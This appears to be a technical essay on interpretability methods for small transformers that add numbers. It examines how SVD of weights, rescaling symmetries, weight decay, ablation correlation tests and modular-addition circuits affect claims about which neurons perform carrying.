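Kruthoff cites an earlier study of image networks, *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021), for the idea. The designers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, had split its first layers into two branches to train it on two processors. One branch had learned black-and-white edge detectors and the other colour detectors. To find out whether networks without branches contain the same division, Voss and colleagues applied SVD to the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of another classifier, InceptionV1. The leading axis separated colour detectors from black-and-white ones, and the next axis seemed to represent frequency, or how fine a pattern the neuron detects. They saw the same two axes in a version of the network trained on photographs of places.

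They had two kinds of support that the addition study lacks. Displaying a first-layer neuron's weights as a small picture shows what the neuron detects, so the label "colour" didn't depend on the decomposition. The result also led to a prediction that a layer with more than two branches would divide by frequency as well as colour. They built a small network with four branches, and it divided this way. For instance, one branch specialised in fine black-and-white patterns and another in coarse colour patterns.

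Taking absolute values prevents the decomposition from distinguishing connections that excite from those that inhibit. Voss and colleagues didn't need this distinction because they wanted to know which neurons connect to which, regardless of sign, but it matters for carrying. In the three-neuron example from the first section, the neurons with reading vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0) had coordinates 0.71 and −0.71. With absolute values, both have 0.71, so a neuron that is active when there is a carry looks identical to one that is active when there is none. In general, a matrix without negative entries has a leading singular vector whose entries never differ in sign, so the neurons' coordinates along that axis can differ only in size.

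The residual stream also makes the size of a weight harder to interpret. In the image network, size has a clear meaning because each weight connects one neuron to another. In an addition network, a carry signal can be spread over many entries of the residual stream, so the signs of the weights matter too. For example, two neurons with reading vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have weights with the same absolute values, but they read completely different things because the vectors are at right angles. Kruthoff describes a decomposition of the weights themselves, which suits this network better.

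### Comparing the plot with the ablated neurons

Kruthoff gives a plot and an ablation for each of the two networks, but doesn't report how many of the zeroed neurons are on the carry side of the leading axis. The paper also doesn't turn the plot into a list, which would require a cutoff, and it doesn't ablate neurons according to their coordinates.

The overlap would need to be large to be evidence that the two methods agree. Suppose we list the 64 neurons furthest towards the carry side in the main network. A random set of 64 would share about 43 neurons, give or take 3, with the 86 that Kruthoff zeroed, so an overlap of 45 would be no evidence of agreement, while 60 would be strong evidence. In the wider network, a random list of 256 would include about 141 of the 282 zeroed neurons. Even a high overlap would be partly expected, because the plots and the ablation list both come from activations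 on the same types of sum. A more direct test of the SVD would be to zero neurons in order of their coordinates and check whether carrying fails sooner than it does in a random order.

### Rescaling neurons without changing the network

Suppose a layer has four ReLU neurons and a residual stream with two entries. The first entry indicates whether a digit needs a carry, and the second holds something unrelated. Neurons A and B read only the first entry, each with reading vector (1, 0). C and D read only the second, with (0, 3) and (0, −3). The matrix whose rows are these four vectors has singular values $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$ and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The leading axis lies along the second entry, so an analyst who uses it to select neurons will choose C and D, which don't read the carry entry.

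Now multiply the input weights and biases of A and B by 4, and divide their output weights by 4. For any positive $c$, ReLU has the property that $f(cz) = c\,f(z)$, so

$$f\big(4\,(r_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\,\frac{w_i}{4} = f(r_i \cdot x + b_i)\,w_i$$

Each neuron writes exactly what it wrote before, for every input. Zeroing a neuron removes the same vector as before. Mean and resample ablation give the same results too, because the replacement values also become four times as large. But the singular values are now $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$ and $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$, and the leading axis has changed:

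| Neuron | Reading vector before | Leading coordinate before | Reading vector after | Leading coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | (4, 0) | 0.71 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0 | (4, 0) | 0.71 |
| C | (0, 3) | 0.71 | (0, 3) | 0 |
| D | (0, −3) | −0.71 | (0, −3) | 0 |

SVD can therefore identify different "carry neurons" for the same function, even when the response to every ablation is the same. This problem isn't limited to the example, since we can bring any neuron with nonzero input weights to the top of the ranking by multiplying those weights by a large enough number. An SVD of the input weights describes only one of many equivalent ways to write the network down. Without a reason to prefer that one, we can learn little about the computation from its ranking.

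*Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives the general definition of this symmetry for ReLU networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a similar problem in an algorithm that builds a network one neuron at a time, where rescaling leaves the output unchanged but can alter which neuron the algorithm adds next. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that one can also preserve the function by splitting a neuron into copies that together replace it, or by adding neurons whose outputs cancel. By combining such changes in a wide enough layer, they could greatly alter the similarities between its activation patterns on different inputs without changing the function.

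Rescaling doesn't affect the activation rule from the last section. If a neuron is more active with a carry than without one, it still is after we multiply both values by 4. Rescaling does change the coloured plots, because it moves the points and changes which neurons count as the most active.

### Weight decay and balanced neurons

One reply is that weight decay keeps trained networks from having arbitrary scales, because rescaling a neuron changes its sum of squared weights. *PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) states the result as the Neural Balance Theorem: among all versions of a ReLU network that compute the same function, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights has $\lVert r_i \rVert = \lVert w_i \rVert$ for every neuron. This follows because multiplying $r_i$ by $\alpha$ and dividing $w_i$ by $\alpha$ makes the neuron's contribution to the sum $\alpha^2 \lVert r_i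 \rVert^2 + \lVert w_i \rVert^2/\alpha^2$, which is smallest when the two terms are equal. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the theorem still holds when the penalty leaves out the biases.

Suppose the output weights of A and B in the example originally have length 16 and those of C and D have length 3. The squared weights add up to 550 before rescaling and 100 after it, so weight decay favours the rescaled version, in which A and B lead. But if the output weights of A and B originally have length 1, the original version is already balanced, and its leading axis belongs to C and D. Weight decay can determine which version of the network we get, but not whether its leading axis is related to carrying.

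Balancing the network does make the ranking more meaningful. In a balanced network, the length of each reading vector is $\sqrt{\lVert r_i \rVert\,\lVert w_i \rVert}$. We can compute this from any rescaled version of the network, since rescaling doesn't change the product. Yang and colleagues point out that this product limits how quickly the neuron's output can change when its input changes. A neuron with a long reading vector can therefore have a strong effect. Theiss and colleagues prove a more general result for networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights removes features that don't affect the output, and each remaining feature counts according to its contribution to the function.

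How well this applies to the addition networks depends on their training. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a small ReLU network under idealised gradient descent with very small steps. The loss gradient changes the squared lengths of a neuron's input and output weights by equal amounts, so only weight decay affects the difference between them. It multiplies that difference by $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. With Kruthoff's settings for the main network (a learning rate of 0.00014, a decay of 0.2 and about 147,000 steps), the difference would fall to about 0.03% of its initial value. It would also start out small, because initialisation draws input and output weights with the same spread and each neuron has 128 of each.

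But Kruthoff trained the networks with AdamW rather than this idealised method. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size and shrinks the weights in a separate operation. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that with this kind of optimiser, shrinking the weights isn't equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. The balance theorem is about the minimum of a loss with such a penalty, so it doesn't strictly apply. Dividing the gradients also breaks the equality that the exponential formula depends on, and training could keep creating new imbalances. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) extended a similar balancing result to separate weight decay with momentum, but for pairs of attention matrices, and momentum is only one part of AdamW.

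A distortion as large as the one in the example therefore seems unlikely in the main network, though nobody has reported the two lengths per neuron needed to check. Rather than rely on training, we can also balance the neurons ourselves before the decomposition by multiplying each $r_i$ by $\sqrt{\lVert w_i \rVert / \lVert r_i \rVert}$. Filan and colleagues met the same problem when they trained networks to form clearer groups. After every training step, they rescaled each neuron so that its input weights and bias together had length $\sqrt{2}$. This removes differences in strength, and in the four-neuron example it makes both singular values equal to 2, so there is no leading axis. Balancing seems better here because a neuron that can hardly affect the output should count for less.

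Weight decay can also align neurons' reading vectors, which affects the SVD plots. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a network with 200 neurons fitted its data within about 450 passes, while its reading vectors still pointed in many directions. Over tens of thousands of further passes, the vectors gathered into a few tight groups. In an SVD plot, such a group would look like the cluster that Kruthoff describes in the main network. It would also raise the singular value for its direction, since $n$ neurons with the same reading vector of length $\ell$ give a singular value of $\ell\sqrt{n}$ when no other neuron reads that direction. A direction can therefore have the largest singular value because a few neurons read it strongly or because many read it weakly.

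### Biases, data and output weights

Even balanced input weights leave out much of what a neuron does, including the effect of its bias, which determines how large a signal must be before a ReLU neuron responds. If the carry entry never exceeds 1, a neuron with reading vector (1, 0) and a bias of −5 is never active, yet plain SVD gives it the same coordinate as an identical neuron without a bias. Ignoring the bias is probably harmless here, because Kruthoff found that setting the biases to zero didn't affect the performance of networks with more than one layer.

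The data matter more, because SVD treats all directions of the residual stream as if they varied equally, and in real inputs some vary more than others. In the original four-neuron layer, suppose the carry entry is either −1 or 1, while the unrelated entry only varies between −0.1 and 0.1. The pre-activations of A and B then vary between −1 and 1, and those of C and D only between −0.3 and 0.3. The leading axis still corresponds to C and D, though the network's actual inputs have more effect on A and B. Applying SVD to the pre-activations on a sample of sums, instead of to the weights, would correct this. It would also account for the normalisation step before the MLP, which in most implementations multiplies each entry by a learned factor that $W_{\text{in}}$ doesn't include. *Beyond Components* keeps the SVD of the weights but uses task data to learn which directions are needed to reproduce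 the model's predictions.

A neuron's output weights determine how its activity affects the answer. Two neurons can both read the carry perfectly but write opposite vectors, so that removing both doesn't change the answer. Feucht and colleagues selected their 28 addition neurons by output weights.

Two of Kruthoff's networks show why this matters. In the network trained on three-digit sums plus 100 six-digit ones, removing the final MLP mostly hurt sums *without* carries. In a three-digit network that Kruthoff trained further on 500 six-digit sums, removing the MLP caused no clear loss of accuracy on sums with carries. Yet the SVD again showed a carrying axis in both, though Kruthoff says the one in the first network may be a combination of the two leading axes. Allowing combinations makes a match easier to find, because the analyst can choose any direction in the plot.

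These results don't contradict each other. A layer that adds one when there is a carry and a layer that corrects the digit when there is *no* carry both have to read the carry signal, and their input weights could be identical. Only the output weights, or an ablation, can distinguish the two.

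## Checking a neuron set by its pattern of errors

Two layers can read the same carry signal and use it in opposite ways, so removing one causes different mistakes from removing the other. If a layer adds the carried one, removing it should make digits one too low wherever a carry was due and leave all other digits correct. Kruthoff measured how well an ablation matched this prediction by correlating the accuracies after the ablation with those of a hypothetical network that can do everything except carry.

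### The correlation test

The test has three steps:

1. Write down the reference pattern. With five types of sum and three digit positions, there are 15 accuracies. The imaginary network scores 0 on the six digits that should receive a carry and 1 on the other nine. Its corrected accuracies are the reverse, because adding one repairs the six wrong digits and spoils the nine right ones.
2. Ablate the component and measure the same accuracies in the real network.
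3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

If $x_i$ are the reference values, $y_i$ the measured ones, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ their averages, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if the lists have no linear relation.

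When Kruthoff removed the whole final MLP from the main networks, accuracy averaged 0.958 on the nine digits that need no carry and 0.085 on the six that do. The numerator is then 3.142, and the two sums under the root are 3.6 and 2.775, so

$$r = \frac{3.142}{\sqrt{3.6 \times 2.775}} = 0.994$$

Including the 15 corrected accuracies hardly changes the result, which is then 0.993.

Kruthoff used the test to follow the final MLP through training. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), Kruthoff removed the MLP, measured both kinds of accuracy and computed the correlation. The correlation began to rise early in training, at about the time of a kink in the test loss. The test loss then fell exponentially for a long time, and the correlation reached 0.98 by the end. Kruthoff suggests that such measurements could be used to track progress during training.

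Here the test checks what a whole component does. Kruthoff selected the neurons by their activations, not by the correlation.

### Shape and size

A correlation does not depend on the scale of the numbers. In some of the networks trained on 10% of the sums, removing about 64 neurons left 57% of the carries in place and all the other digits correct. The 15 accuracies are then 1 where the reference has 1 and 0.57 where it has 0. The correlation is therefore 1, higher than for the main networks, where carrying almost disappeared. It would still be 1 if removing the neurons caused just one error in every hundred carries.

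The corrected accuracies help with this. If every error is off by one in the direction that the correction reverses, each corrected accuracy is one minus the ordinary accuracy. The 30 numbers then always average 0.5, and the correlation measures each of them from that fixed level. If the digits that need no carry are all correct and a share $p$ of the carries survives, the result is

$$r = \frac{7.5 - 6p}{\sqrt{7.5\,\big(4.5 + 12\,(p - 0.5)^2\big)}}$$

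This gives 0.70 for $p = 0.57$. The scale is unintuitive: losing 90% of the carries gives 0.99, losing half gives 0.77, and losing none still gives 0.20. An untouched network scores above zero because 18 of its 30 values agree with the reference and 12 disagree. On the 15 ordinary accuracies, the untouched network has no score, because all its values are 1 and the formula divides by zero.

The following table compares these cases with two invented ones. Its last column gives the average difference between the 30 measured values and the reference.

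| State of the network | r on 15 accuracies | r on all 30 | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main networks without the final MLP | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 57% of carries survive, other digits correct | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Nothing removed | undefined | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Every digit that needs a carry is replaced by a random wrong digit | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| No carries, and half of all column sums are wrong at random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

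In the first invented case, the network outputs a random wrong digit wherever a carry is due, rather than a digit that is one too low. Only the corrected accuracies can reveal this, not the ordinary ones, because a random wrong digit is one too low only one time in nine. But the score of 0.72 is almost the same as the 0.70 for a network that makes only carry errors, and makes them less than half the time.

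The test does worse on the second invented case, in which the ablation has destroyed half of the column addition and all of the carrying. The correlation is 1 even with the corrected accuracies, because the high values have all dropped to 0.5 and the low ones have all risen to about 0.06, which leaves the points on a straight line. Damage to column addition therefore lowers the correlation only if it affects some types of sum or digit positions more than others. To show that an ablation spared the other steps, one has to look at the accuracies themselves or at a measure like the average difference.

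For the same reason, the correlation is a poor way to rank neurons. On the 15 accuracies, a neuron that causes a few carry errors can tie with a set that stops carrying altogether. The 30-value version distinguishes them, but it doesn't penalise a set for containing neurons that do nothing. If ten of Kruthoff's 86 neurons were enough to stop all carrying, those ten and the full 86 would both score 1.

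### Which correlations count as high

If the 15 accuracies were shuffled at random, the correlation would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.27, so 0.98 would be extremely unlikely. But real ablations don't damage digits at random. An ablation that ruins the hundreds and tens digits of every sum and spares the units isn't specific to carrying, but it scores 0.58 because the units digit never receives a carry, so a score of 0.6 would be weak evidence.

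A score is easier to interpret when the result is also compared with reference patterns for other failures. One such failure is a network that always adds a one to the hundreds and tens digits, whether or not they need it. When Kruthoff removed the decision head, the attention head that helps determine where a carry goes, the accuracies correlated at −0.48 with the missing-carry pattern and at 0.98 with this always-carry pattern. The test therefore clearly distinguishes the head from the MLP. However, the correlation with the always-carry pattern was nearly perfect even though the digits that should have received an unneeded one under that pattern were still right almost half the time.

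A middling correlation can come from a single exception, which the table of individual accuracies will show. In Kruthoff's three-layer network, removing the final MLP gives a correlation of 0.83 on the 15 accuracies. The main cause is that the network still got the tens digit right 99% of the time in sums where the tens digits add up to nine and a carry comes in. If that accuracy had been 19%, like that of the hundreds digit in the same sums, the correlation would have been above 0.99.

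This type of sum makes up only 4% of the dataset (20,250 of the 500,500 pairs), so the exception would barely affect a single accuracy computed over all sums. It has full weight in the correlation because each type counts equally. Sorting the sums into types therefore does much to reveal the exception, even without computing a correlation.

### Sorting questions by the steps they need

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, sorted sums in a similar way. They studied a one-layer network with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer from left to right. Their classes follow from the steps that a question requires:

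- *Base Add* questions need only the sum of the digits in each column.
- *Make Carry 1* questions also need a carry into the next column.
- *Use Sum 9* questions also need a carry to pass through a column whose digits add up to nine.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) follows much the same scheme and also names the case where a column uses a carry and passes another one on.

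Quirke and Barez then ablated parts of the network and looked at which questions it got wrong. In one experiment, they removed all the attention heads at one token position at a time and tested the network on more than 100 handmade questions and 64 random ones. They grouped the wrong answers by which digits were wrong. When they ablated the position just before the network writes the second answer digit, 97 answers had only that digit wrong, and the next largest group had 7 answers. Ablating each of the other positions that mattered also mainly caused errors in a single digit, which was different for each position. The network evidently works out each digit separately, one position before writing it.

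In another experiment, Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average and measured the loss on Base Add questions. For two of the heads, the loss rose only from 0.05 to 0.08. For the third, it rose to 3.7, which corresponds to giving the right digit a probability of about 2.5%. They concluded that the third head does the base addition.

The experiment shows that the head is necessary for base addition, but it can't show that the head does nothing else. The classes are nested, so every question needs base addition, and if ablating a part causes errors on Base Add questions, it will usually cause errors on the others too. Errors are more informative when the model gets a harder class wrong but still gets the easier ones right. Kruthoff's scoring partly avoids this problem by treating each digit separately and checking whether a wrong digit is exactly one too low.

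Quirke and Barez hypothesised that the MLP combines two possible results from one head, three from another and ten from the last, and has memorised the answer digit for each of the 60 combinations. They state that they had not proved this experimentally.

The classes also helped show where the intact network already made errors. It handled 45 + 55 but had trouble with 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through more than one column. An analyst who removed a component and tested only sums like 445 + 555 could mistake these errors for damage from the ablation, so each class needs a baseline from the intact network.

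A baseline is especially important during training. Quirke and Barez found that the loss on Base Add questions fell before the loss on questions with carries. A network at that stage may add columns correctly but not carry at all. Removing any component that column addition doesn't need, even one that does nothing, would then produce a perfect match to Kruthoff's reference pattern. Computing the correlation for the intact network at the same epoch would rule this out. Kruthoff doesn't report that comparison but does show that accuracy without the MLP on a digit that needs a carry began to fall around the kink in the loss. That suggests the network had been getting some carries right without the MLP and came to depend on it more, which is better evidence than the rising correlation alone.

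### Finer classes in networks that add reliably

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) followed up on the one-layer network's trouble with long carries in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. They trained two-layer networks that made at most about one error in a million additions. They sorted questions by how many columns a carry runs through, from none to all. Then they replaced the output of each attention head or MLP at each token position, one at a time, with its average, and recorded the simplest class of question that failed and the answer digits affected. In a five-digit network, 36 of these units mattered.

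Such a map can rule out an algorithm even if it would give correct answers. Quirke and colleagues first supposed that the network marks which columns reach ten and which add up to nine, then combines the marks. They dropped this algorithm because the map seemed to leave too few units to finish these steps before the first answer digit. They settled on one in which each column has one of three states: it certainly produces a carry, it produces one only if it receives one, or it certainly doesn't produce one.

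The finer classes also matter when a network has two routes to the same information. In one of the networks, an early position works out whether the tens column passes on a carry. Patching showed that a later position works this out again from the two tens digits and relies on the earlier result only when the two results differ, as happens when a carry passes through a nine. Removing the earlier result should therefore damage the hundreds digit only in those rare sums. If the test set lacked them, the later position would seem not to use the earlier result at all.

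Classes of test problems can reveal side effects only on the tasks they include. Quirke and colleagues put a trained addition network inside a larger one and trained the result on both addition and subtraction. In one such network, 48 units came from the addition network. Of these, 42 affected addition, 40 affected subtraction with a positive answer and 29 affected subtraction with a negative one. Some units that had detected carries now also detected borrows. An analyst who tested only addition could find exactly the errors expected from a missing carry and wrongly conclude that such a unit is used only for carrying.

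### Signalling a carry and adding it

Even a perfect match with the reference pattern doesn't show which step failed. Digits that need a carry come out one too low if the network never detects that a column reaches ten, if it detects this but never passes the result on, or if it passes the result on but never adds the one. Failures of the last three of Kruthoff's four steps can therefore all produce the same 30 accuracies.

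Kruthoff's decision head can be distinguished from the MLP only by the error the network makes without it, adding too many ones. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a more general account of such cases. It includes an experiment on small transformers that look up a value in a list, where one of two markers determines how to read the query. In four of five networks, ablation left the network applying one of its two rules to every query. In the fifth, which rule remained depended on which of two nested sets of components was removed.

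For carrying, the two rules are "add one" and "leave the digit alone". Removing the signal that selects between them could make the network always leave the digit alone, which would produce the same errors as removing the neurons that add one. The result could also depend on the replacement value. Replacing the decision head's output with its output on a matched sum without a carry, instead of with zero, should make the carry disappear. A component that only signals whether to carry would then score close to 1 on a test meant to find the component that adds.

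Quirke and colleagues met this problem in their networks. Ablation showed that both an attention head and the MLP after it were necessary, at one token position, for working out whether the tens column produces a carry. They had no separate method for examining the MLP, so they attributed the calculation to both. Patching showed that, at the position where the network works out the tens digit, one head's activations depended on whether the units digits produced a carry, and changing those activations moved the tens digit by one. Two other heads supplied the sum of the tens digits. Quirke and colleagues patched only attention heads, so their results show which head supplies which information, but not what the MLP does with it.

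In Kruthoff's networks, the final MLP has almost nothing after it, so its neurons probably don't just signal to a later adder, but they could still have different roles. In one network, the vectors for the tens digit form a pentagon just before the final MLP, with digits five apart sharing a corner. Sums that need a carry form a second pentagon, turned by one corner. To bring sums with the same answer together, the MLP has to undo this turn. A neuron that responds only to the carry can't do this alone, because it adds the same vector for every digit, which moves the whole pentagon without turning it. Some neurons must therefore respond to the digit as well. Removing these neurons might cause the same kind of error as removing neurons that respond only to the carry.

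Splitting the results further, by the sum of the digits in the column, could help. Suppose a few neurons only turn a 7 into an 8. Without them, about 18% of the hundreds digits that need a carry would be wrong, which would look like a weak effect on carrying in general in Kruthoff's 15 accuracies. Sorting the results by column sum would put all the errors in one group.

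## Neurons grouped by frequency in a modular addition network

The pentagons in Kruthoff's network show digits arranged on a circle, which the final MLP has to rotate. Modular addition networks do their whole computation on circles, and researchers know most of the algorithm, so these networks are useful for testing ways to find the neurons responsible for a step. Given $a$ and $b$, the network must output the remainder of $a + b$ after division by a fixed number $p$, with no columns or carries to handle. On a clock face, for example, $p = 12$ and 10 + 5 gives 3.

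In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 30% of all pairs for $p = 113$. The network first memorised its training pairs and only much later began to get new pairs right, a delay known as grokking. The researchers then worked out how the trained network adds.

### Adding on a circle

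The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\omega_k a$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$, and the network represents it by $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$.
2. Attention and the MLP add the two angles. They produce $\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$ and the matching sine.
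3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights turn these into the score $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when $c$ is right.
4. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Take $p = 7$ and the sum 5 + 4, whose answer is 2. With $k = 1$, each step around the circle is 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is 102.9° after a full turn, the angle of 2. The scores with frequencies 1 and 2 are:

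| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but by a margin of only 0.38. Together they raise the margin to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score close to the right one on one frequency score much lower on the other. Nanda and colleagues' main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In that network, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998 on frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 on frequency 35.

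In the ideal algorithm with a prime $p$, ablating one frequency never changes the answer, because the remaining frequencies still score the right answer highest, though by a smaller margin. An analyst who measured only accuracy could therefore conclude that no frequency is necessary. Nanda and colleagues mainly measured the loss, which also rises when the network becomes less confident in a correct answer.

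### Grouping neurons and checking what they write

Nanda and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation on all input pairs and fitted it with sines and cosines of a single frequency, including products of two of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. They grouped these 433 neurons by frequency. The group for frequency 14, for instance, has 44 neurons.

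The output weights then provided a check on the groups, which came from activations alone and so could have failed it. Multiplying these weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores gives 113 numbers for each neuron, the amounts by which it raises or lowers each possible answer's score when active. Within a group, these numbers form a wave with the group's frequency, and every other frequency is negligible. Kruthoff's lists of carry neurons were not checked in this way.

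Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the computation. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their single-frequency fits | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the fits that depend on $a + b$ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove all but the five key frequencies from the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
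| Keep only ten directions in the MLP's activations, two per key frequency | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions are necessary and sufficient for low loss. Removing everything else lowers the loss further, so the rest is mostly noise. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. Four more networks with different starting weights each used three or four frequencies, which varied between networks.

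However, none of these experiments removes a group of neurons. Taking frequency 14 out of the scores removes it no matter which neurons contributed it, including the 79 that fit no single frequency well. The evidence that the 44 neurons work with frequency 14 is strong, but no experiment has tested whether they are necessary as a set. Zeroing them would test this, and should have nearly the same effect as removing frequency 14 from the scores. If it did much more damage, the neurons would also be doing something else, and if it did much less, other neurons would also be contributing to that frequency. Zeroing a different frequency's group would be a better control than zeroing a random 44 neurons, which would take about 9% out of every group.

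Training with dropout can also make the groups less clean. Dropout zeroes neurons at random during training, so the network has to work with some of them missing. Nanda and colleagues' dropout networks used five to nine frequencies, while their other networks used two to five. With the lowest dropout rate, the expected cosines explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in the scores.

### Equal singular values leave no leading axis

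SVD of the input weights can find the space that a frequency group reads, but it can't say which neurons in the group matter. The sine and cosine of a frequency span a plane in the residual stream, and the group's neurons read this plane at different angles. Three neurons are enough to show the problem. Let their reading vectors be $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, 0.866)$ and $(-\tfrac12, -0.866)$, which are 120° apart. Then

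$$W_{\text{in}}^{\top} W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both singular values are $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, so neither axis leads. Any two directions at right angles in the plane give a valid decomposition, because for every rotation $R$,

$$\sigma\,[u_1\; u_2]\,[v_1\; v_2]^{\top} = \sigma\,\big([u_1\; u_2]R\big)\big([v_1\; v_2]R\big)^{\top}$$

The neurons' coordinates depend entirely on which directions the software happens to return:

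| Neuron | Coordinate if the first axis is (1, 0) | Coordinate if it is (0, 1) | Distance from the origin in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| (−½, 0.866) | −0.41 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| (−½, −0.866) | −0.41 | −0.71 | 0.82 |

Depending on the axis, the first neuron's coordinate is either the largest or zero. Only the plane and the neurons' relative positions are fixed. In practice, singular values are rarely exactly equal, but when they are close, tiny differences determine the axis. Lengthening the first reading vector by 1% sets the leading axis to (1, 0), and shortening it by 1% turns the axis by 90°. Balancing the neurons helps with the rescaling problem described earlier but not with this one, because all three neurons are already equally strong.

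Trained networks have this structure too. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the weights with which 44 hidden units read one circle in a network without attention, trained for $p = 59$. The squared weights add up to about 35.7 for one coordinate of the plane and 36.1 for the other, which gives singular values of 5.97 and 6.01. Leaving out one of the 44 units, with reading vector (0.235, −1.337), turns the leading axis by more than 70°.

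The near-equality is no accident, as a result by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, makes clear. They trained networks with one layer of 512 neurons for $p = 23$. Each neuron's input weights formed a cosine wave with one frequency and its own phase $\varphi$, the angle at which it reads the circle. For their mathematical analysis they replaced ReLU with squaring. A neuron with phase $\varphi$ then adds to the score of answer $c$ an amount proportional to

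$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\big[\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(\omega_k c + 2\varphi) + \cos(\omega_k(a+b+c) + 4\varphi)\big]$$

Only the first term in the square brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and cancel across a group when $\sum e^{2i\varphi} = 0$ and $\sum e^{4i\varphi} = 0$. For neurons of equal strength, the first condition also makes the two singular values equal, because it means that $\sum\cos^2\varphi = \sum\sin^2\varphi$ and $\sum\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi = 0$. The group's leading axis therefore becomes less meaningful as these two terms cancel more completely.

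These networks had all 11 frequencies, with neurons of similar strength. If each frequency had exactly the same number of neurons, all 22 singular values would be equal, and the leading axis could mix several frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports nearly equal numbers of neurons per frequency in a more general version of the task.

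Decomposing the pre-activations instead of the weights has the same difficulty. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) applied principal component analysis, which is SVD after subtracting averages, to the pre-activations of one frequency group at a time. In a network that receives $a$ and $b$ side by side, four components each explained about 25% of the variance. Researchers have also decomposed 400 snapshots of the weights of Nanda and colleagues' network during training. About five components stood out, and one seemed to hold the memorised pairs, but the others were hard to interpret even for people who knew the algorithm.

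Unlike a circle, a carry signal is either present or absent, so one direction can represent it. But an analyst should compare the first two singular values before interpreting one neuron's coordinate. Kruthoff suspected that the carrying axis in one network was a combination of the two leading axes, and near-equal singular values would produce such a combination.

### A second algorithm and its errors

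Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in architecture can lead to a different algorithm for the same sums. They call the method of adding angles the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network averages the points for $a$ and $b$. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and $a + b$ alone determines which line. The MLP then works out the line using only absolute values, without multiplication.

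The weakness is that when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The score becomes

$$\big|\cos(\omega_k(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is close to zero for such pairs. The two algorithms should therefore make different errors, which can be seen by sorting the sums by the difference $a - b$. Zhong and colleagues sorted them this way after reducing the embedding to a single circle. In a network with constant attention, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain differences, while in a network with ordinary attention it didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores for each of its three main circles, while the Clock formula explained 75%.

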